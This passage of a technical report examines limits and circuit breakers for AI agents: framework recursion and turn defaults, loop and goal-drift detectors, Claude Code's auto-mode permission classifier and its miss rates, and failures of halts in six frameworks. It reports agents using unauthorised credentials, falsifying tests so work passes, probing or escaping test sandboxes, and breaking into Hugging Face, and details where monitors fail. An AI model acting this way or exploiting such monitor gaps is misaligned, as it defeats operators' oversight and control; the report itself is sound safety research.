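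**Recursion depth.** LangChain's LangGraph framework represents an agent as a graph of steps. LangChain's *Graph API* explains that the recursion limit counts super-steps, which are rounds of execution. Steps that run in parallel share one round, so the limit is hard to relate to the amount of work. In the forum thread *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, a developer named nirgi reported a run with 17 model queries and 60 tool calls that stayed under a limit of 50. Another member worked out from the source code that each query had taken one super-step and each batch of parallel tool calls another, for a total of about 33 to 35.

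Programmers can add hooks, pieces of code that run before or after every model query, and some kinds of hook use a super-step each time they run. With a recursion limit *L* and *h* such hooks, the agent can make roughly *L* / (*h* + 2) queries. A limit of 50 allows 25 queries with no hooks, 16 with one and 12 with two. Adding a hook can therefore halt runs that used to finish under the same limit.

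**Time.** A time limit covers slow tool calls as well as slow model replies, but a bad network connection can use up the time allowed to an agent that is working properly. With the sample time limit in the same forum thread, the harness checks the clock only before each model query, so a hung command would run past the deadline. OpenAI's *Running agents* describes a separate timeout for individual tool calls, although a request that has already left the machine may still take effect after the timeout.

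**Tokens or money.** A spending limit controls the bill directly but does little to prevent side effects, because an agent can delete a folder for a fraction of a cent. CrewAI, a framework for teams of agents, lets programmers cap the number of requests per minute, but this only slows an endless loop without ending it. Filling the context doesn't necessarily end the run either. According to CrewAI's *Agents*, the framework by default summarizes the history and continues, though programmers can set it to stop with an error instead.

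**Retries.** A retry limit counts errors, so it won't stop a loop in which every call succeeds but achieves nothing. Retries can also repeat side effects. When LangGraph retries a step, it reruns the step from the beginning and resends any message the step had already sent. LangChain advises programmers to write steps that are safe to repeat, for example by checking whether a change already exists before making it.

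### Default limits in three frameworks

Many programmers never change the default, so it determines how long a runaway agent can continue.

| Framework | What the main limit counts | Default | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph for Python | Super-steps | 10,007 | The run stops with an error |
| LangGraph for JavaScript | Super-steps | 25 | The run stops with an error |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Turns | 10 in version 0.6.0 | The run stops with an error, unless the programmer has supplied a fallback reply |
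| CrewAI | Iterations | 20 or 25 | The agent has to give its best answer so far |

LangGraph's default recursion limit in Python is about 400 times the figure LangChain gives for JavaScript. The Python default was 10,000 from version 1.0.6 and rose to 10,007 in version 1.1.4, while the JavaScript figure is still 25. A simple agent that alternates between the model and its tools could query the model about 5,000 times before reaching the Python limit. LangChain's *recursion_limit*, a reference entry for its core Python library, also still gives 25, so a programmer who consults that page instead of LangGraph's would expect the agent to stop much earlier.

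The OpenAI figure comes from *Core agents*, a guide to a 2025 version by an outside company, Tessl, and may have changed since. CrewAI's own pages give conflicting iteration limits, 20 in *Agents* and 25 in *Customize Agents*. CrewAI also allows two retries after an error and sets no time limit unless the programmer adds one.

A limit set in code does not always apply once the agent is deployed. In *Increasing recursion limit on deployment*, the developer rkauf describes raising LangGraph's recursion limit to 100, which worked on their own computer, but the deployed version still stopped at 25. The problem was easy to notice because runs failed. If a deployment ignored a lowered limit, the developer might not notice until the bill arrived.

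### Bound coverage

A limit helps only if it covers the path that repeats, a condition Hou and colleagues call bound coverage. Suppose one agent repairs auth.ts with a limit of 20 turns, and a second agent reviews the result and sends it back if it finds a fault. Each time the work comes back, the first agent starts a new run with another 20 turns. After ten rejections, it could have used more than 200 turns without exceeding its limit. Only a cap on the number of reviews, or a budget that both agents share, would end the exchange.

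Conversely, a limit on the outer process may not stop an endless loop inside one of its steps. An assistant that NVIDIA published as an example for other developers contains such a loop. When the model returns an empty reply, the code adds the message "Respond with a real output" to the history and queries the model again, with no cap on the number of attempts. If a loop like this runs inside a single LangGraph step, the recursion limit does not count the repeats, because the whole step counts as one super-step.

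Framework limits have also had gaps in coverage. PraisonAI's *Execution config* notes that the framework's iteration limit now controls every internal loop, whereas some loops used to have fixed limits of 5, 10, 20 or 50, even if the programmer had set a different limit, such as 3.

### A search of 6,549 projects

To find out how often real code lacks an effective bound, Hou and colleagues built IAL-Scan, which analyses a program's source code without running it. They applied it to 6,549 public Python projects that used any of eight agent frameworks and had at least one star on GitHub, excluding tutorials and isolated examples.

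IAL-Scan first translates each project into a common description that lists its loops, model queries, tool calls, stored data, exits and limits. The description includes connections that exist only through a framework, such as two agents that hand work to each other. IAL-Scan then builds a graph from this description and looks for cycles that an agent can enter and that lead to actions that are costly or add to the stored state. It checks whether a limit covers each cycle, and does not count an exit that depends on the model's output as a limit. Finally, the language model GPT-5.5 examines the remaining candidates and removes those that look harmless.

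The code analysis produced 340 candidates in 264 projects, and GPT-5.5 reduced these to 74 reports. Two of the researchers read the code behind each report and confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects, a precision of 91.9%. In the other six cases, the loop was real but had a limit that IAL-Scan did not detect. In one project, a supervising agent had a default limit of three iterations.

| Type of failure | Confirmed cases |
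|---|---|
| Retrying after an error or a rejected result | 17 |
| Repeated tool calls | 16 |
| Conversation between several agents | 14 |
| Cycle in a workflow | 9 |
| Messages that trigger the same process again | 7 |
| One agent restarting, delegating to or evaluating another | 5 |

The researchers inferred from the code that 65 of the 68 failures could run up model costs and 19 could fill the context. They did not report how often any of the loops had run out of control, and many may never do so if the model behaves normally.

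At least 0.7% of the projects are affected. To look for missed cases, the researchers gave the same 264 projects to Codex and to GPT-5.5 working through the files one at a time. They reviewed 239 places that these searches had flagged but IAL-Scan had not, and found seven more failures. But these searches also missed cases. Codex found 50 of the 68 known failures and hit a time limit or an error in 75 projects, while the file-by-file search found 23 and read only part of the code. IAL-Scan had found no candidates in the remaining 6,285 projects, and nobody checked those for missed failures.

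The last stage is also somewhat unreliable. In three runs on the same projects, the code analysis produced the same 340 candidates each time, but after GPT-5.5 filtered them, the reports included 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed failures. A developer who scans a project once could therefore miss a loop that a second scan would report.

IAL-Scan also treats a framework's default limit as effective, however high it is. A loop that LangGraph would stop only after 10,007 super-steps could pass the check, although it might be very expensive. Hou and colleagues also excluded loops in which the agent keeps varying its actions without making progress, because these cannot be identified from the source code. The study therefore does not cover an agent that keeps rewriting auth.ts in different ways without fixing the fault, provided its loop has a limit.

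### What a late halt costs

The cost of a loop grows faster than the number of turns because the model rereads the history at every turn. Suppose that each turn adds 2,000 tokens. The model reads 2,000 tokens in the first turn, 4,000 in the second and 2,000 × *n* in turn *n*. The total over *n* turns is

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + *n*) = 1,000 × *n* × (*n* + 1).

An agent therefore reads 110,000 tokens in 10 turns, 650,000 in 25 and 10.1 million in 100. Going from 25 turns to 100 increases the total more than fifteenfold. In a loop of 100 turns, the first 71 account for only half of the tokens, so a breaker that trips after turn 71 still saves the other half.

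The bill may rise less steeply, because model providers often charge less for text they have processed recently. The cost per turn also stops growing when the context is full. At 2,000 tokens per turn, a context of 200,000 tokens fills up after 100 turns. If the harness then summarises the history and continues the loop, the cost per turn drops and then climbs again.

### Detecting repetition and lack of progress

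A fixed limit stops a productive agent at the same point as a stuck one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, describes three detectors meant to tell the two apart.

To detect a loop, the harness can compute a hash, a short code derived from a piece of text, for each action together with its result, and look for the same hash among the agent's recent steps. The result is included because an agent can have good reason to repeat a command. For example, it may rerun the tests after each edit, and the hash changes if different tests fail. This method takes little compute and catches exact repetition, but it misses a loop if the test output includes the time of day, because every hash is then new. It can also halt the agent wrongly when two sensible edits in a row leave the same test failing with the same message.

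The second detector looks for similar actions instead of identical ones. The harness converts each action into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and scores the similarity of consecutive actions, where 1 means their embeddings point in the same direction. The handbook suggests that an agent is probably stuck if the similarity exceeds 0.95. This catches an agent that keeps rewording the same search. It could miss one that alternates between two different actions, and it could stop one that is legitimately reading twenty files with similar names.

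The third measures progress on the task and intervenes if there is none for a set number of steps. For the repair of auth.ts, the measure could be the number of failing tests. This comes closest to detecting the actual problem, but someone has to choose a measure for every kind of task, and a bad choice causes both kinds of error. A careful repair may break several tests before it fixes any, and an agent that falsifies the tests appears to be making progress.

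The handbook gives no error rates for these detectors. Even a low rate matters, because the harness applies the detector at every turn. If a detector wrongly fires on 1% of turns and the errors are independent, it will interrupt 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, of 100-turn runs that are not looping. Real errors tend to cluster in particular tasks, so the actual share would probably be lower, but people working on those tasks would see false halts frequently.

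The choice of response can reduce the harm from a false alarm. The handbook suggests telling the model that it seems to be repeating itself, blocking the repeated action for one step, returning to a saved point before the loop began, or handing the partial results to the user. A hint to the model does little harm if the alarm was false, so a sensitive detector could trigger the hint and a stricter one could halt the agent. Returning to a saved point restores the agent's memory but does not undo its outside actions, such as sending an e-mail.

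Detection is harder when an agent keeps starting new runs. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Does Not Compose*, describe agents that repeatedly find and complete their own work, often for many rounds with nobody watching. Such an agent may resubmit finished work or repeatedly claim to be almost done, while its irreversible actions accumulate without any progress. Limits that reset with each run never take effect, so their system, LoopHarness, stores its counts of risky actions outside the run and carries them over between rounds.

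Wu and colleagues measure false halts and missed halts separately, as well as the delay between a violation and the halt, because a system that refused everything would otherwise look safe. With LoopHarness, agents still completed 96.9% of the targeted tasks when there was no attack. This result covers the whole system, which is designed mainly to resist attacks that build up over several rounds, so it does not show how well any one part detects an agent that is merely stuck.

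### Tight and loose limits

A low limit stops a loop before it costs much, but it also stops long, legitimate runs. LangChain acknowledges that complex graphs may reach the recursion limit even when nothing is wrong. LangChain's *RECURSION_LIMIT_FLOOR* documents a setting that rejects limits below 25 because they would break valid runs. LangGraph greatly raised its Python default, which avoids such false halts but leaves the programmer to set a limit low enough to control costs.

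Loose limits raise the bill and give a stuck agent more time to try something that nobody approved. That extra time may have contributed to OpenAI's July incident.

The harm from a false halt depends on what happens to the unfinished work. In the OpenAI forum post *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a user reported being unable to retrieve the last tool result after an agent hit its turn limit, even though the agent seemed to have done part of the job. OpenAI's SDK lets programmers return a prepared reply instead of an error, and LangGraph can save the agent's state after each super-step so that the user can resume the run with a higher limit. Before resuming, someone can check whether the agent was making progress. If a script resumes the run automatically with a fresh allowance, however, the limit no longer caps the total number of turns or steps.

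The forum member who answered nirgi recommended two levels of limits. The lower limits count things the operator cares about, such as 15 model queries and 60 tool calls, and end the run cleanly with its results intact. The recursion limit, set at 200 super-steps, only catches faults that get past them. The example numbers are far too low for a large coding task, and the forum member gives no measurements to support them. Two levels still make sense for longer runs, because an operator can adjust the lower limits to the task and keep the recursion limit as a backstop.

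## Departure from the task: detecting goal drift and scope violations

An agent can stay within every limit on turns and spending and still do the wrong thing. It may switch to a different task, or finish the assigned one by means that nobody approved. To catch this, a circuit breaker needs some measure of what the user wanted, which is much harder to compute than a count of turns. Researchers have proposed several such measures, and one of them, the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, is already in everyday use.

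### Goal drift, scope violation and replanning

Goal drift occurs when an agent's actions move away from the task it was given. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, also count failures to do something the goal requires. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) separates two faults that need different repairs. Either the goal has disappeared from the agent's context, or it is still there but the agent has lost track of what it refers to. In the second case, an agent might still intend to repair the login code but work on the wrong file.

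A scope violation is an action outside the permitted targets or means, even if it serves the task. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes the boundary as *B* = (*D*, *T*, *S*, *H*): the data the agent may access, the tools it may use, the task it may work on and how long it may continue. A single action outside any of these four limits is a violation.

An agent that discovers something new often should change its plan, so replanning is neither goal drift nor a scope violation. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) therefore compares a run with a set of faithful ways to do the task, and a run that matches any of them has not drifted. But nobody can list all the faithful ways to repair a real program. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) calls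 distinguishing acceptable adaptation from goal drift an open challenge with no standard measure.

Three things that the agent repairing auth.ts might do show where the definitions are clear and where they are not.

Suppose the agent changes a test's expected result so that the faulty login code passes. This fits the user's literal request for passing tests, but it is goal drift because the user wanted a working login. It would also be a scope violation if the user had put the test files off limits. The same edit is a proper repair when the test itself is wrong, so a detector that checks only the edit cannot distinguish goal drift from a repair.

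Suppose instead that the repair needs a software package nobody mentioned, and the agent installs it. The goal has not changed, so this is replanning. Whether it is also within scope depends on what the user allows. Anthropic's auto mode explicitly exempts packages already listed in the project's own files, and the classifier evaluates any others.

Finally, suppose the tests need a server that rejects the agent's login. The agent searches the computer for another token, finds one and uses it to finish the repair. It has pursued its assigned goal, but nobody gave it permission to use that token. In a similar case from Anthropic's internal incident log, an agent met a login error and began searching settings files for other credentials.

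Measuring an action's similarity to the goal does little to detect this last case, since looking for a login token is closely related to repairing login code. The action is wrong because the agent lacks permission, and the goal description may not mention permissions.

### How often agents depart from their task

Arike and colleagues put agents in charge of a simulated share portfolio. Each agent had standing instructions either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions, and the two goals required different shares. The agent then received news reports and e-mails containing arguments for the other goal, but no orders to adopt it. The drift score compares this run with a baseline run without such pressure. If the agent put 80% of its budget into shares that suited its assigned goal in the baseline and 60% under pressure, the score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2.

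Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the instructions simply stated the profit goal, but were much lower when the agent was told to pursue only that goal. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

Those models are long out of date. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the pressure test with newer ones, and all except GPT-4o-mini showed practically no drift over 30 steps. But when the newer models took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction. Across all the experiments, only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift. In one variant, models invested new money correctly but kept the wrong shares they had inherited.

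The handover experiments used the history of a single weak model, so they don't show how common inherited drift is. But they suggest that if an operator uses a circuit breaker to halt a drifting agent and lets a better model continue from the same history, the better model may drift too.

*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in OpenCode, a real coding harness. In each run, the agent received 12 programming requests under one standing rule, while comments in the code argued against that rule. One rule told the agent to skip a repeated login check to save time. By the ninth request, GPT-5 mini was breaking this rule in all ten runs, whereas Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly ever broke it.

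Agents broke rules that weakened security or privacy far more readily than rules that protected them. Much of this drift therefore made the code safer, but it still counts as drift because the instructions had authorised the less secure version. Because the drift increased over time, a check on the first few requests would have missed most of it.

Cao and colleagues studied scope violations in settings with no attacker and no argument against the rules. Each of their 648 tasks has a permitted solution and a tempting shortcut outside the agent's authority. In one example, an agent has to draft a follow-up e-mail. It already has the contact record it needs, but it can also search a manager's mailbox. The models ran as live agents, but the tools and data were simulated.

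The more capable models committed violations in 43 to 61% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 92% of the tasks, but only 40% without a violation. Llama 4 Maverick had a violation rate of 3%, mainly because it completed only 27% of the tasks. If a detector's developers measured only violations, they could mistake an agent's inactivity for compliance.

Most of the violations were avoidable, because 86% of the tasks analysed had at least one run that succeeded within the rules. The percentages do not describe ordinary use, because Cao and colleagues accepted a task only if test models had taken a shortcut in at least two of eight trial runs. People who checked a sample of 20 tasks found the permitted solution feasible in only 14.

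### What the detectors read and when they act

Detectors differ mainly in the information they use. This determines which departures they can recognise.

| Detector | Input | Output | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text distance | The goal and an action, both as text | A number | The distance exceeds a threshold |
| Fixed rules | A proposed action or a sequence of actions | Permitted or forbidden | The action breaks a rule |
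| Prediction | The run so far | A forecast of whether the run may become unsafe | The forecast is unfavourable |
| Persistent risk total | Evidence of violations from every round of work | A running total | The total is too high for the next piece of work |
| A second model | The user's messages and the proposed action | Allow or block | One block, or several, depending on the design |

### Distance between the goal and the action

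This kind of detector compares the embeddings of two texts, as some loop detectors do. *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025) gives the usual formula for the cosine distance between two embeddings, treated as vectors **u** and **v**:

*D*(**u**, **v**) = 1 − (**u** · **v**) / (‖**u**‖ ‖**v**‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths. For **u** = (3, 4) and **v** = (4, 3), the products add up to 24 and each vector has length 5, so the distance is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04. A distance of 0 means the vectors point the same way. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but the calculation still takes far less computation than a query to a language model.

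Some designs use the distance only to warn or evaluate. *Learning to Choose* (2026) describes a multi-agent system that compares the agents' outputs at fixed checkpoints, some of which only pass a warning to the next agent. *Kalman-Inspired Runtime Stability and Recovery in Hybrid Reasoning Systems* (2026) computes the distance between the system's current state and the original task to evaluate runs but not to control them.

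A test of a drift guard from a working system supports this caution. The guard compared a rewritten instruction with the original and was supposed to fire at a distance of 0.4. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) gave it 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, and it fired on none of them. One changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug", and the distance was 0.04, as small as in the example above.

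The guard failed because the distance largely reflects wording. Changing one word can reverse an instruction, while a faithful paraphrase may change nearly all of them. Even with the best threshold for the test data, the guard's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on faithful and unfaithful rewrites) was at most 0.58, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

Some newer embedding models were considerably better at telling reversals from paraphrases when Frias matched the amount of shared wording. But with one of these models, the guard did no better than chance on separately written texts. The study used small text collections and covered one deployed guard, so other guards may do better. Comparing a goal with an action is probably no easier than comparing two instructions, since a shell command shares few words with the request it serves.

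### Rules and predictions

Fixed rules avoid the problem of interpreting meaning because someone has decided in advance exactly what to forbid. *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (Xu, Li et al., 2026) describes two such systems. AgentSpec checks individual actions against constraints, and Agent-C checks the order of tool calls. A rule about individual actions might forbid changes to test files, while a rule about order might require the agent to run the tests before it submits its work.

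The rule about test files would reliably stop the agent from falsifying a test, but also from correcting a wrong one. A rule against reading credential files would catch the search for another token if its author had listed the right files. Rules do produce the same result every time. Saebo and colleagues found simple pattern matching more reliable than a language model for detecting violations, although they had chosen constraints that pattern matching could check.

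ProbGuard, also described by Xu and colleagues, predicts which runs may reach an unsafe state. In principle, such a system can intervene before the agent breaks any rule. However, forecasts can be wrong, and Xu and colleagues note that interventions rescue some failing runs but disrupt others that would have succeeded.

Xu and colleagues' own system, ECLoop, reduces this problem by delaying an action instead of ending the run. At the start of a task, a language model lists what the agent should examine before it edits the code, such as other functions that depend on the one it wants to change. Ordinary software then checks the record of the run and holds back each edit until the agent has examined the items required for it. They tested ECLoop with live agents on 500 programming tasks, using two models and two harnesses. The share of tasks solved rose by 4.8 to 11.8 percentage points, and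 the agents used up to 12.1% fewer tokens.

ECLoop could help prevent hasty or mistaken edits, but it does not check whether an action is permitted, so an agent could examine everything on the list and then use a forbidden credential.

### Evidence that builds up over a run

Some departures become visible only when a detector adds up evidence from many steps. LoopHarness, the system that Wu and colleagues built for agents that keep finding their own work, carries a risk total from one round to the next. If *r* is the strongest evidence of an attack or violation in round *i*, the total is

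Ξᵢ = max(*r*ᵢ, γᵢ Ξᵢ₋₁).

The factor γ is normally below 1, so old evidence gradually loses weight. With γ = 0.5, a total of 0.8 would fall to 0.4, 0.2 and then 0.1 over three rounds with no new evidence. But once the agent's work breaks one of certain fixed rules, for example on authorisation, γ stays at 1 and the total never falls.

Wu and colleagues exclude both an action's importance and a reviewer model's uncertainty from the total. Deleting a database is serious, but it is not a sign of trouble if the user ordered it. If importance counted, an agent with a legitimate but delicate job would gradually lose its freedom to act.

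In tests on tasks from an existing safety benchmark, attacks that built up over several rounds succeeded 0.1% of the time against LoopHarness and 88.4 to 97.6% of the time against the comparison systems. The attacks were constructed for the experiment, so the result is weaker evidence about agents that drift without an attacker.

Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, adds up much smaller signals. A simple statistical model learns from healthy runs what the next step usually looks like, including the agent's text, its tools and its response times. The monitor then measures how surprising each new step is and keeps a cumulative sum:

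*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ − κ)

Here *z* is the surprise, and κ is an allowance for normal variation. If κ is 0.5 and every step has a surprise of 0.7, the sum grows by 0.2 per step and reaches 2 after ten steps, even though no single step stands out.

Dubey tested the monitor on live agents, with at least 770 runs using real tools. Five sets of runs included deliberately introduced goal drift, and the monitor caught 66 to 86% of cases in four of them. But it did not transfer well. When Dubey calibrated it on one model and used it on another, it raised a false alarm in 75% of healthy runs. On a collection of runs from another project, with the threshold set to allow about 5% false alarms, it caught only 4.8% of failures. Most of those runs ended within three steps of going wrong, which left little time for evidence to accumulate.

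A much simpler check did better on some of the same runs. It recalculated the agent's final total from the tool results and checked that the agent had made every required call. Recalculating the total alone caught 60% of failures and raised no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, while the monitor caught 54% with false alarms in 17%. The check works only when software can recalculate the answer, which is rarely possible for tasks like code repair.

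Results from simulated agents can look much better. *DriftNet* (2026), a classifier trained to recognise runs hijacked by a planted instruction, made 26 errors in 1,722 test runs (12 misses and 14 false alarms). But those runs came from a generated collection. *AgentDrift* (2026), a dataset of hijacked runs by simulated agents, comes with a warning not to use it to measure how often attacks succeed against live agents. Dubey's experience suggests that a detector's accuracy may also change considerably on new agents.

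### Thresholds and persistent halts

Any detector that produces a numeric score needs a threshold, and a run may cross that threshold only briefly. In *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, Fernandez (2026) distinguishes two types of halt. The system keeps an estimate of drift and compares it with a threshold θ. A halt is transient if the estimate falls back below θ within a fixed window, and persistent if it stays at or above θ for the whole window.

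For example, with a threshold of 0.4 and a window of five measurements, readings of 0.5, 0.45 and 0.3 would make the halt transient, while readings of 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7 would make it persistent. An automatic routine can try to resume the run after a transient halt, but a persistent halt requires a decision by an authorised person. The software that runs the agent may not clear a halt by changing its own baseline.

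A longer window gives automatic recovery more time, so fewer halts go to people. Neither a short nor a long window helps if the drift estimate is poor. An agent that has falsified a test might never cross the threshold, because its actions stay close to the subject of the task.

Fernandez tested the halting procedure with a mock model, a program that stands in for a language model. In separate runs with six real open models, Fernandez measured how many steps each model took to drift. The number was stable for each model that drifted but differed between models by a factor of up to 1.7. The largest model did not drift within 500 steps. Fernandez concludes that operators have to measure the threshold for each deployment instead of predicting it from the model's size or design.

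### Auto mode as a judge of permission

Auto mode uses a second model, a classifier, to decide whether the user has authorised an action. According to Anthropic, read-only tools and edits inside the project folder run without a check. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier unless the user has set a narrow rule that allows them. The classifier's fast first stage flags actions that look suspicious, and its second stage reasons about those before blocking or allowing them.

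The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. The agent therefore cannot use its explanations to persuade the classifier to approve an action, and text planted in a file or web page does not reach the classifier directly. Anthropic also tried a version that read only the tool calls. It missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly requested.

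This design treats the three auth.ts examples differently. The classifier never examines the falsified test, because the edit is inside the project folder, where the user can review and reverse it. It allows a package that the project already lists. It should block the search for another credential, which is one of the behaviours Anthropic designed it to catch. Auto mode therefore mainly detects scope violations and offers little protection against goal drift within the project.

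Anthropic measured the classifier's errors on real tool calls by its own staff and on a small set of real actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data theft missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets through more of the dangerous actions. Anthropic's statement that auto mode catches roughly 83% of overeager behaviour comes from this stage's 17% miss rate. That rate is based on about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30%. The 52 cases also include only actions that someone noticed.

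In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. A user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to correct this with better instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

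Later tests were more favourable. The firm Apollo Research attacked auto mode with synthetic cases. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about the project, and its miss rate on those and similar attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

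Ambiguous instructions can make the results much worse. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a secondhand summary of an outside stress test, reports a miss rate of 81.0% and a false-block rate of 19.8% over 253 actions. The test deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets next to each other. Some actions never reached the classifier, but it still missed 70.3% of the forbidden ones that did. These cases were unusually hard, whereas Anthropic's figures come from ordinary work.

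### Small error rates over many steps

As with the loop detectors, a false-alarm rate of 1% per step means about a 63% chance of at least one false alarm in 100 independent steps. At auto mode's rate of 0.4%, the chance is 33% over 100 checked actions and 98% over 1,000, so few long tasks would finish if every block ended the session.

Auto mode therefore halts only after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. If errors were independent, three false refusals in a row would occur in about one in 160,000 runs of 100 actions. The real rate must be higher, because after a harmless action is refused, the agent is likely to try something similar, which the classifier may refuse for the same reason. Anthropic publishes the rate of false refusals but not of false halts.

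Misses add up in the same way. An agent that attempts four overeager actions, each with a 17% chance of getting past the classifier, has a 53% chance of succeeding with at least one. Wu and colleagues similarly calculate that, for agents that work in rounds, a defence that is 95% effective in each round is more likely than not to fail at least once in fourteen rounds. They warn that this calculation also assumes independent errors.

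The share of correct blocks depends on how often agents misbehave. Suppose one action in 1,000 is overeager. Among 10,000 actions, the classifier would catch about 8 of the 10 overeager ones and wrongly block about 40 harmless ones, so five out of six blocks would be mistakes. A user who sees mostly mistaken blocks may start to override them with little thought, much as users approve permission prompts.

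The number of blocks is poor evidence that a detector works. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, include a refusal, and takes this as a sign that the classifier is useful. But if the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of safe actions, about 10% of sessions with 26 checked actions would include a refusal even if no agent ever did anything dangerous.

### Monitors for tests without the usual safeguards

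Anthropic chose a stricter response for its own high-risk tests than for auto mode. After the incidents of 2026, it built a classifier that checks whether an agent is aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape from it or unexpectedly gaining internet access. A single detection is enough for the classifier to block the action before the harness carries it out, end the task and alert a person.

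The difference makes sense because a false halt in a test usually wastes one run, while a missed halt could harm outsiders. The classifier's target is also narrower than goal drift in general. An attempt to leave a sealed environment is a departure whatever the agent's reason. Anthropic has not published error rates for this classifier. Anthropic asks outside evaluators to run similar monitors and to give the monitors the permitted scope of each exercise, which they need to detect violations.

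OpenAI has tested its monitors on the records of the Hugging Face incident. One of them, auto-review, is a Codex feature in which a second model examines tool calls that need extra permissions. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested. Another monitor also reads the model's written reasoning. OpenAI says the current version of this monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

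Reading the reasoning has an advantage over auto mode's approach because a plan may reveal a forbidden purpose before any single action looks wrong. But auto mode's classifier can still catch a harmful action when the written reasoning hides the action's purpose. Anthropic regards the two methods as complementary.

OpenAI's tests are weaker evidence than a trial on new incidents, because the company already knew what had happened and had expanded its monitoring in response. OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate, so a monitor that flagged a large share of ordinary runs could have achieved the same result. An earlier alert would have prevented the break-in only if staff had responded more firmly than they did to the warning of 27 June.

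## What it takes for a halt to stop the agent

A circuit breaker has to stop the agent as well as detect a problem. After the breaker trips or a user presses "cancel", something has to keep the agent's unfinished actions from taking effect, and popular agent frameworks often fail to do this. Some agents also have a built-in safety check that issues warnings but doesn't block any actions. When a person decides whether to halt the agent, as at OpenAI in July, that person has to receive the alert and have the authority to act on it.

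### Four conditions for a halt

Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, defines a halt by its consequences in the outside world. The definition applies to gated effects, the side effects that the operator meant the halt to control, and has four clauses:

1. While a run waits for approval, no gated effect happens.
2. If the user rejects an action, it never happens.
3. When a run resumes, it does not repeat any action.
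4. After the framework reports a cancellation or timeout, no further effect of the run happens.

An effect happens at its commit point, the moment after which the tool can no longer take it back. For an e-mail, this is when the program hands the message over for delivery. An agent that keeps composing an e-mail after a cancellation therefore satisfies the definition, as long as it never sends the message. The four clauses don't require anyone to decide, so a run that waits forever for approval also satisfies them.

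Suppose an agent handles orders for an online shop and an employee has to approve refunds. The agent may request a refund and an e-mail confirming it in the same turn, and many frameworks carry out such requests in parallel. The framework pauses the refund for approval but still sends the e-mail. If the employee then rejects the refund, the customer already has a message promising the money. Khan calls this a sibling leak.

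Resuming a paused run can execute an action twice. Suppose the agent charges a customer's card and then, within the same step, asks for approval to ship the goods. Some frameworks resume by rerunning the interrupted step from the beginning, which would charge the card again.

An orphaned effect is one that happens even though the run that started it was cancelled. For example, an employee cancels a run while a payment is in progress, and the framework confirms the cancellation. But the payment tool is running in its own thread, a part of the program that executes separately, so it still sends the money.

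Timeouts can fail in much the same way. For example, the framework reports that the e-mail tool has timed out, but the e-mail goes out a few seconds later. An employee who sees the error and tries again will send a second copy.

### Tests of six frameworks

Khan tested six frameworks for these failures, using small programs with scripted tool calls and no language model, so the results depend only on the framework. Each program recorded exactly when every effect happened, and Khan set the criterion for a failure before each test.

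| Framework | Does a parallel action proceed during an approval pause? | Does an action repeat when the run resumes? | Does an effect land after cancellation? | Does an effect land after a timeout? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph for Python | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the tool runs in its own thread | Yes |
| LangGraph for JavaScript | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, if the tool runs in its own thread | No |
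| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, if the tool runs in its own thread | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, if the tool runs in its own thread | No; it rejects time limits on tools it cannot interrupt |
| CrewAI | Not applicable | Not tested | Yes, if the tool runs in its own thread | Yes; the caller also has to wait until the tool finishes |

All five frameworks that can ask for approval before an action let a parallel action through. The parallel action finished before the framework returned control to any program that could relay a person's decision, so a faster reviewer could not have stopped it. CrewAI had no pause to test because it lets people review an action only after the tool has run.

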